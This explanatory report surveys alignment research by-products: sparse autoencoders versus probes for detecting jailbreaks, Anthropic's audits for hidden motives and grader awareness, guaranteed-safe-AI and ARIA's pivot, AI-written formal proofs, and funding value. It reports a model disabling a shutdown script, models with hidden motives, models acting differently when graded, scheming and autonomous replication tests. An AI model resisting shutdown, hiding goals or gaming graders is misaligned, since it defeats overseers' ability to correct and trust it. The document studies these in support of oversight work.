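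### Features in models of DNA

Finding patterns that nobody has named is also attractive in biology. Goodfire has applied its methods to models that the Arc Institute, a research organization, trained on DNA. A feature in such a model might correspond to a known part of a gene or to something biologists have not yet described. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* presents the work as a real-world application of interpretability, but it is an interview with Goodfire's own chief executive, Eric Ho, so it is weak evidence that the features have led to new discoveries in biology.

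### Comparisons with ordinary probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations and so has more opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns.

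They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Both sets also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained.

| Probe | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the data | Much worse |
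| About 20 SAE features | Fit the data | Distinctly worse |

Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE may have worked as intended while the linear probe succeeded by combining many concepts.

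SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts in the original data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the probes. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that, on average, they did worse than ordinary probes in each kind of condition. SAEs initially seemed useful for finding flaws in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to do better, recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. The two projects shared some researchers,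 including Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, so they are not fully independent.

These comparisons say little about the use of SAEs to find concepts nobody thought to look for, because a probe needs labeled examples.

A feature can also look correct but be useless for monitoring. In a 2026 experiment on artificial data, researchers knew the true concepts and could check whether an SAE had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction as each one. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of these apparently correct features never became active when the concept was present, compared with 77% in a degraded SAE. A monitor relying on such a feature would always miss the concept, though some of these features could still steer the network.

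DeepMind's team reduced its research on SAEs after its own results and similar ones from other groups. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help debug mysterious failures, but they thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team did not abandon SAEs entirely, and later released Gemma Scope 2.

### Newer tools in Anthropic's audits

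By June 2026, Anthropic was relying less on SAEs too. It reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. It examined the flagged transcripts mainly with natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short written explanation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses and reconstructs activations, but the compressed form is text that a person can read directly.

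Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

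In the Mythos 5 audit, SAEs also failed to find signs that the model was representing the fact that its work would be graded, although NLAs and probes both found them. Anthropic wanted to measure how often this happened because it might make the model behave differently in training than in ordinary use. Anthropic suspects that either its SAEs had no suitable features or its method of interpreting them was inadequate, since awareness of a grader is made up of simpler ideas. DeepMind had offered a similar explanation for its trouble with harmful intent.

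| Model | Use of SAEs | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | No better than simple steering at suppressing awareness of tests | Steering |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Groups of features found with contrasting prompts | An early form of NLA |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Monitoring of training and analysis of harmful actions | Emotion and personality directions, an early form of NLA |
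| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Failed attempt to measure awareness of graders | Probes and NLAs |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None reported in the main analysis of activations | NLAs |

Convenience probably contributed to the change. In its June 2026 research update, Anthropic still called SAEs valuable for studying safety-relevant behavior, but described using them on transcripts as "unwieldy" because there are so many active features to sort through. The SAEs averaged over a whole turn of conversation were an attempt to reduce this work. They still gave better descriptions on turns 150 times as long as the average turn in their training data, but they were an experiment on a small open model.

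NLA explanations sometimes contain made-up details, and their claims about a model's reasoning are hard to check. NLAs also generate hundreds of tokens for each activation they explain, so running one on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Anthropic therefore uses probes to find suspicious transcripts and NLAs to study them. Probes take less compute to detect a known concept, and NLAs are easier to read when the concept is unknown, so there is less need for SAEs.

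### The dispute between Nanda and Gao

In early December 2025, Nanda and Leo Gao published opposing views of what interpretability should aim for. Nanda leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Gao worked on OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda announced that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer models and would work on problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe. His best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves about progress unless they test their methods on a task that matters in its own right. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, though nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful, and they learned far more from comparing SAEs with linear probes.

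Nanda also recommends trying simple methods first. His team investigated apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. Without needing to examine the model's activations, the researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

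Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. A scheming model and an honest one may behave identically in tests, so researchers may need to know how a model works to tell them apart. Gao compares this to fixing software with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Gao also argues that understanding should carry over better to future systems, because researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it is about to stop working.

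Gao argues that ambitious research does have good ways to measure progress. One test is to replace a network's activations with ones predicted from human explanations and see whether the network still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones, which still leave plenty of room for improvement.

As evidence of progress, Gao points to the shrinking size of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behavior. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. OpenAI's more recent work explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect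 because OpenAI trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 team studied an existing model.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that a person cannot keep all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Another defended Gao, arguing that practical methods usually find a warning sign and then select against it, which favors models that hide the sign. This commenter added that a deeper understanding might let developers correct the underlying problem.

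Both positions are more moderate than the titles suggest. Nanda thinks some researchers should continue ambitious work and accepts that his approach may miss breakthroughs. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. They differ more on what future AI systems will look like. Nanda expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models and thinks they may arrive fairly soon, which favors tools that work now. Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different, which favors knowledge that does not depend on the details of current models.

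Anthropic's audits have since moved closer to Nanda's position. NLAs describe what a model represents without explaining how it computes anything, and Anthropic adopted them because they were useful. But it is hard to know when an NLA is wrong, which is the kind of problem that worries Gao. Ambitious research has continued on a small scale. Later posts that link to Gao's include AlgZoo (January 2026), about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted, and a June 2026 report on a workshop about applying statistical physics to ambitious interpretability.

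### Adoption and the original goal

SAEs have reached the middle level of adoption. Anthropic used them to monitor the training of at least one major model, and OpenAI has used them to debug misbehavior. Unlike misuse probes, they did not become part of a product in either case, and Anthropic came to rely on them less within months. They remain common in research.

Researchers are still far from fully reverse-engineering a modern language model. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 captured only part of what one layer represents, and even a perfect SAE would not explain the model's computation. As a next step, Gao hopes that researchers can build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018 and that is much smaller than current models.

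## From guaranteed safe AI to tools for verifying software

In guaranteed safe AI, the AI system can stay a black box as long as something outside it can prove that its actions are safe. The largest attempt to build this, a British government program, has since narrowed its goal to better tools for proving properties of software. AI systems became very good at writing such proofs in 2026, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the program.

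### A gatekeeper for a water tank

Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety guarantee that covers the AI and the hardware and software around it. A gatekeeper checks each action the AI proposes and allows it only if there is a proof that the action meets the safety specification, or a low enough bound on the risk that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The safety specification requires the tank to hold between 20 and 100 cubic meters at all times. According to the world model, the pump adds $u$ cubic meters each minute, which the AI chooses, and the town draws $d$, which can be anything from 2 to 6. If the tank holds $L$ now, it will hold $L + u - d$ a minute later. The verifier approves a pump setting only if the level stays in range for every possible draw:

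$$L + u - 2 \le 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L + u - 6 \ge 20$$

| Level now | AI's proposed setting | Possible levels a minute later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 99 to 103 | Blocked |
| 95 | 5 | 94 to 98 | Approved |
| 24 | 1 | 19 to 23 | Blocked |
| 24 | 6 | 24 to 28 | Approved |

When the verifier blocks a setting, a simple backup rule can take over, such as pumping 6 when the level is below 60 and 2 otherwise. This rule is safe at every level in the range, so a tank that starts in range stays there no matter how long the system runs or what settings the AI proposes. The proof covers every possible sequence of draws, whereas testing could try only some of them.

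The specification is easy to write for a tank but not for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the one for the tank, are at level 3.

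### When the world model is wrong

The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. If a pipe bursts and drains 30 cubic meters in a minute, the tank can fall below 20 even though the verifier approved every setting. Economies, ecosystems and people are much harder to model than tanks.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

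$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000 per minute for the tank. The guarantee is then 98.6% for a day, 65% for 30 days, and about 0.5% for a year. These are lower bounds, so the real system may do much better, but a useful long-term guarantee needs an extremely accurate model.

A more cautious model would allow for larger draws, but if the town might draw anything from 0 to 90 cubic meters, no pump setting is provably safe, because the possible levels span 90 cubic meters and the safe range spans only 80. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest checking safety against a set of things people might do. A broad enough set can likewise rule out every useful action.

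They also reply that AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which is possible only in a world predictable enough to model. This reply is less convincing, because an AI might predict the world well using knowledge that nobody can write down as an auditable model. The guarantee also has to cover every plan the AI might try, while the AI needs only one to work.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can check and argue about explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can write good enough assumptions for the cases that matter most.

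David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, gave a fuller answer in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. In his view, a world model has to settle questions such as whether someone can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it does not have to forecast the weather years ahead. He expects this to be feasible because scientific laws tend to be short, even though the best engineering designs are too complicated for anyone to follow. An AI could supply an equally complicated proof that its design is safe, and a computer could check the proof. People would only have to audit the scientific assumptions, which he thinks might take hundreds of thousands of scientists.

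Even then, the method would work for only some tasks. Dalrymple would keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed environment and give it only problems with exactly one correct answer, so that it could not hide a message or a flaw by choosing among correct designs. Specifying a protective mask this tightly might take 50 ranked criteria, most of them only to break ties. He estimates that tasks people could specify this way generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

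### The Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, set aside £59 million for a program called Safeguarded AI and made Dalrymple its director. The program began in mid-2024 and originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

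The plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program had three parts: tools for writing world models and proofs, machine learning to produce an AI that could use the tools, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes an £18 million award to a single nonprofit for the machine-learning part. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

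ARIA canceled that part in November 2025, shortly before the applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably choose none of the teams, because general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities he wanted anyway. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop at once.

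ARIA then dropped a planned second round of industrial applications. An earlier version of the program's page, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that these were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. But rapid progress had falsified a hypothesis central to the original plan, that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Once companies sell such AI to everybody, offering a safer alternative no longer keeps the dangerous version off the market.

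In May 2026, Ammann set out the revised plan in a new program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million to the tools, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Under its current call for proposals, teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week stages, and a separate team attacks the results.

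Cybersecurity suits the method because the world model is much easier to write. Engineers build processors to follow an exact written description, and few other parts of the world work that way. ARIA also expected faster results from software than from industrial projects. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

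Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the program, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, has succeeded him as director. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that researchers would find a safe way to use AI and that every country and company with enough computing power would then adopt it. He still thinks finding a safe way is technically possible, but he no longer thinks such wide adoption is politically possible. One reason is that China, according to Reuters, has a huge project to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, which he thinks makes a joint slowdown unattractive to its leaders. In 2022, he also expected the research to take five to ten years, but he now thinks it needed to be ready by now.

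He now expects dangerous AI systems to exist alongside a larger number of aligned ones. Formal tools would help the aligned systems prove things to each other and cooperate in defense. This is a large retreat from the 2024 paper, which sought a guarantee that did not depend on trusting the AI. In the new plan, most of the trust comes from other alignment methods. One open question that Ammann's thesis lists for the program is how well those methods keep working.

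The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked how proofs about small pieces of software could ever make society safe. Dalrymple proposed verifying that powerful systems can do only narrow, protective things, for example that an automated factory makes masks and cannot make drones. This answers only part of the question, because it helps only against threats for which somebody has already identified a narrow defense.

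### How a computer checks an AI's proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical claims and proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel checks every step. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are two of the most widely used proof assistants. To verify software, someone uses the formal language to describe the program and the property it should have, then proves that the program has that property.

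Suppose a program adds up $n$ numbers stored at positions 0 to $n-1$. It starts with $i = 0$ and, as long as $i < n$, reads the number at position $i$ and increases $i$ by 1. The property to prove is that it never reads outside the list. The proof uses the fact that $0 \le i \le n$ before every check of the condition:

1. The fact is true at the start, when $i$ is 0.
2. If it is true and $i < n$, the program reads position $i$, which is inside the list.
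3. The program then increases $i$ by 1. Since $i$ was less than $n$, the new value is at most $n$, so the fact is still true.

In Lean, the main part of step 3 is a single line:

`theorem step (i n : Nat) (h : i < n) : i + 1 ≤ n := h`

The claim comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The proof here is `h`, the name of the assumption that $i < n$. This is enough because Lean defines "less than" for whole numbers so that the assumption and the conclusion mean the same thing. If a programmer had mistakenly written $i \le n$ as the condition for continuing, the program would eventually read position $n$, which is outside the list. Step 2 would then be false and the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it, which is why failed proofs are a good way to find bugs.

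Real programs need thousands of such steps, which is why verification used to be so expensive. An AI system can write a proof, read the kernel's error messages and try again until the kernel accepts it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and it is small enough for experts to examine.

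AI systems have quickly improved at writing computer-checked proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, reported that an early version of Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own.

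### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

A month later, Anthropic and the startup Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared components that programmers build into other software. The proofs cover the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

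The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input under 64 megabytes could make the test program crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

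According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

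The guarantee covers less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes most of the guarantee's limits.

| | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | The output is correct |
| Code | 239 test entry points | Every other way of using the libraries |
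| Inputs | Under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Execution | One thread, compiled for RISC-V processors | Several threads at once, or other processors |
| Surroundings | A mathematical model of the processor and Linux | That real machines always match the model |

An image library that never crashed would pass even if it turned every photograph black. In at least one case, though, Claude proved the stronger result that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

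The usual comparison, with the verification of seL4, exaggerates AI's advantage. Verifying this small operating system kernel took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that pace, 180 million lines of proof would take 18,000 person-years. But proofs about machine instructions need more lines than proofs about source code, and people might have written much shorter ones. The seL4 team also proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is far more than proving that it doesn't crash. AI has made a useful but limited kind of verification practical for ordinary software.

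Other groups published similar results within weeks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents two security firms' proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

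As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes are more likely to come from the specification or the model. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that even seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert had bugs after years of expert review. Far fewer people will review each AI-written project. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software package into Lean, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. The bugs were real, but a smaller version of the world-model objection applies, because a proof about an AI's translation of a program doesn't show that the program itself is correct.

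### Where the verification tools came from

Most of the techniques are older than guaranteed safe AI. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that by 2005, researchers had used Rocq to check a proof of the four-color theorem and to verify CompCert. In the 2010s, the US defense research agency DARPA ran a program called HACMS, which put verified software, including seL4, into real vehicles. Ammann's thesis cites HACMS to show that the approach works in principle, since the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Military research therefore influenced the alignment program more than the reverse.

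The AI side of these tools came largely from efforts to automate mathematics. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues counted on this research to make verification easier. They did not present it as a result of their own program, although one of them, Christian Szegedy, had worked on it for years.

| Tool or project | Main source | Connection to guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq and Lean | Mathematics and programming-language research | None, since both are older |
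| seL4 and HACMS | Operating-systems research and defense funding | A precedent that ARIA cites |
| Proofs for 123 libraries | Rocq, fuzz testing and general-purpose AI | Some shared interests, but no known direct link |
| Signal proof | Lean and AI for mathematics | No known direct link |
| ARIA's modeling and proof tools | Safeguarded AI | Direct |

Theorem is the closest case. One of its founders, Jason Gross, worked on internet security and proof assistants, according to *Jason Gross*, a profile from MATS, which trains alignment researchers. Gross has also led research on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Y Combinator, which backed the company, says the team's earlier work includes cryptography used in trillions of internet connections a day. The other founder, Rajashree Agrawal, told VentureBeat that the aim was to let everyone oversee AI systems as skilled as the best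 programmers. Theorem therefore has a motive related to alignment, but its methods came from verified software. The stated aim of its project with Anthropic was to protect software against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Under a strict reading, the case fails both the stated-aim test and the transmission test for a by-product of guaranteed safe AI.

AI-assisted verification would probably have arrived at the same time without guaranteed safe AI. The best evidence is that ARIA canceled its machine-learning work because it expected other developers to produce the same abilities without its help. Commercial demand was also growing. The trading firm Jane Street is building a formal-methods team because coding agents have made proofs easier to produce and generate more code that needs checking.

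An older alignment program produced some verification software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to know how an AI could trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Löb's theorem makes this hard because it prevents a consistent system from proving in general that whatever it can prove is true. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar got around this in the proof assistant HOL4 by adding a strong assumption from set theory. Their code turned proofs about provability into ordinary proofs. The code was a working research prototype, but there is no clear evidence that anyone used it in practice, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's projects rely on different proof assistants.

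### What Safeguarded AI has built so far

The program's own tools are at an early stage. Dalrymple said in the 2026 interview that the work on world models was still all theory, with nothing for outsiders to try. He said a thesis of several hundred pages would set out the mathematics, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027. The program is also developing Kolm, a proof assistant and shared database designed to let very large numbers of AI agents work on one proof. It is meant to exchange results with Lean. The code is public, but Dalrymple described it as very early.

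One project has reached potential users. The startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA says HASH is working with industrial partners to test the results, but they are not yet in regular use. The program's tools are therefore at the research level of adoption at most. Formal verification in general reached public products years ago without them.

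ARIA also hopes that AI companies will use its free tools to train their models. A proof-checking kernel is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a program can pass the tests by handling only the cases they include, while a proof has to cover every case. The training reward would still depend on the specification, and a model could learn to exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

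## Whether by-products justify funding long shots

None of the five ambitious programs has reached its goal, so only their by-products or whatever chance of success remains could justify their funding. Most people who cite the by-products give the programs too much credit. If somebody else would have found a valuable technique six months later, the program contributed only the benefit of having it six months earlier.

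### Putting a value on a by-product

A rough formula for what a program added through one by-product is

$$\text{value of by-product} = b\,t - h$$

where $b$ is the technique's benefit per year, $t$ is the number of years by which the program brought it forward, and $h$ is the harm from having it sooner. For the program as a whole,

$$\text{net value} = p\,V + (b\,t - h) - c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the program reaches its main goal, $V$ is the value of reaching it, and $c$ is the cost. If there are several by-products, each adds its own $b\,t - h$.

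In this invented example, a program costs $40 million and has a 1% chance of reaching a goal worth $1 billion, so that chance is worth $10 million. Its one by-product brings $25 million of benefit a year, and also does $5 million of harm for each year gained.

| Years gained | Chance of main goal | Benefit of by-product | Harm | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $10 million | $6.25 million | $1.25 million | $40 million | −$25 million |
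| 1 | $10 million | $25 million | $5 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $10 million | $125 million | $25 million | $40 million | $70 million |

The program breaks even if it gains a year and a half. Nobody can observe how many years it gained, and a guess such as "one or two years" could mean either a loss or a profit.

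The value of the main goal matters even more. If solving alignment is worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of solving it is worth $10 billion, and the by-product hardly affects the result. But if the chance is really 0.001%, it is worth only $10 million. Nobody knows how to tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance for research of this kind. By-products therefore matter most to funders who doubt that the main goal is achievable.

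The real techniques score high on different parts of the formula. Alignment programs may have brought large sparse autoencoders forward by several years, but companies have used them only for a few narrow jobs. Misuse probes protect products with a huge number of users, but alignment programs brought the probes forward by a few months at most. RLHF has a large benefit and arrived perhaps one or two years early, so its net value depends mainly on how much harm it did by speeding up AI, which Christiano and Habryka could not agree on.

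### Good outcomes and good decisions

A good funding decision can turn out badly. A bet with a 10% chance of returning 20 times the stake is a good one, although it loses nine times out of ten. A badly reasoned grant can also produce something useful by luck. A by-product that nobody expected can therefore improve a grant's outcome without making the decision to fund it any wiser.

The funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) explains why Open Philanthropy then gave $3.75 million over three years. A machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants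 in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

It remained skeptical after consulting its technical advisers, but thought the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because the research was so different from other work on AI safety. That is an argument about $p$ and $V$. By-products were not among the reasons it gave, so a later by-product would not show that the reasoning was sound.

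Such reasoning is hard to prove wrong, because "nontrivial" is not a number, and even a number would be hard to test. If a funder correctly gives each of 20 independent projects a 10% chance of success, all 20 will still fail 12% of the time. With 40 projects, the chance that all fail is only 1.5%, so a funder who saw that result was probably too optimistic. Few funders of alignment research have made that many comparable bets, let alone published their odds in advance.

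The same difficulty came up in comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal. One commenter asked which projects had been major successes, which failures had been justified by what MIRI knew at the time, and how it had divided its budget among them. An employee, giving a personal view, described a research push of 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced "(essentially) nothing". Both can be true, since a good bet can fail. The employee also thought that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances had been fairly accurate, but listed none of them, so outsiders cannot check.

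### What an ambitious goal can add

The case for funding long shots is that they lead people to work on problems nobody else has a reason to study. Large sparse autoencoders are the best example, since no product needed a list of millions of features. ELK also led researchers to test probes on questions that a model answers wrongly, which a company would not have needed to do if it only wanted to block dangerous requests.

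Ambitious programs also train people, who often carry more from one program to another than papers do. In 2020, Evan Hubinger at MIRI mentored Mark Xu, who was then starting out in AI safety and co-wrote the ELK report the following year. Some of MIRI's spending therefore contributed to ELK, though ELK doesn't obviously draw on MIRI's theories. Ignoring this effect would be a mistake, but it is hard to measure because Xu might have entered the field anyway.

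Programs can also start institutions. ARC, which had published the ELK report, also housed ARC Evals, a project that tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. ARC Evals worked with Anthropic and OpenAI and concentrated on autonomous replication, in which a model keeps itself running on a rented server, obtains money, and makes more copies of itself. The testers gave a model tools for running code and controlling a browser, then set it a relevant task, such as installing an open language model on a server. If the model tried something potentially harmful, they simulated the result, for example by intercepting its email to a stranger and having a researcher reply. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. ARC Evals later left ARC and became METR, an independent nonprofit.

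METR shows that an ambitious organization can produce a useful institution, but it is weaker evidence that pursuing ambitious goals yields useful by-products. Beth Barnes, who ran the project, had earlier studied debate with human participants, and Christiano advised it, so its people came from alignment research. But the team described the project as "largely siloed from ARC's other work", and its tests did not use any result from ELK. ARC housed the project, advised it and probably gave it some credibility. A funder could have provided most of that by backing Barnes directly.

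Activation steering, which Anthropic and OpenAI have used to find the causes of a model's bad behavior, is more closely tied to a theory. Shard theory attempts to explain how trained agents come to have goals. It holds that an agent has several goals, each active only in some situations, and that its past rewards help predict which will be active. To test such predictions, Alex Turner and colleagues studied a small network that moved a simulated mouse through mazes toward cheese. When they subtracted a "cheese vector" from the network's activations, the mouse ignored the cheese. They later applied the same idea to language models.

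Activation steering has a real connection to shard theory but does not depend on it, and somebody who rejects the theory can steer a model just as well. *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that had already steered language models with learned vectors. Its own contribution was a simpler way to get the vector, by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. Years earlier, researchers working on image generators had made faces smile by adding a vector. Because so many others were close to the idea, shard theory probably brought steering forward by months rather than years. The method has since spread well beyond alignment research. *ExpertLens*, a 2025 paper by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, describes activation steering as an effective way to adjust generated text without much additional data.

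### Money aimed directly at the tool

A funder who wants a particular tool can pay for it directly. In the invented example, the ambitious program had a net value of $10 million if it gained two years. Suppose a team working only on the tool could have gained the same two years for $10 million. Its net value would be $30 million, and the funder would have another $30 million to spend on something else. A fair comparison is with the best alternative use of the money, which may be better even when the program passes the counterfactual test.

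The objection is strong where the need was obvious, as it was for misuse probes and automated proofs. ARIA in effect accepted the objection when it moved Safeguarded AI's machine-learning funding to software tools. It is weaker when nobody knows in advance which tool to ask for. In 2020, a funder could have asked for a cheaper way to detect harmful requests, but would hardly have known to ask for a dictionary of a language model's features.

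Useful tools may also speed up AI development. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that safety research probably accounts for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and extra effort brings diminishing returns in such a crowded field. He compares withholding alignment methods to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will oppose them.

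Christiano allows that particular cases may be exceptions, and the most successful by-products are the most likely exceptions. A technique that spreads to every major AI product probably makes those products more useful, so $b$ and $h$ tend to be large together. Someone who cites RLHF as the great practical success of alignment research should therefore expect its harms to be larger than average too.

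### Programs that left few techniques in use

Judging long shots by their success stories is misleading because it leaves out the failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that funders back 100 programs at $10 million each. Five leave by-products worth $60 million each, and the rest leave nothing. Those five return six times their cost, but the 100 programs together cost $1 billion and return $300 million. People remember prosaic alignment, debate and the others partly because of the techniques now associated with them, so these programs are a poor sample of everything funders tried.

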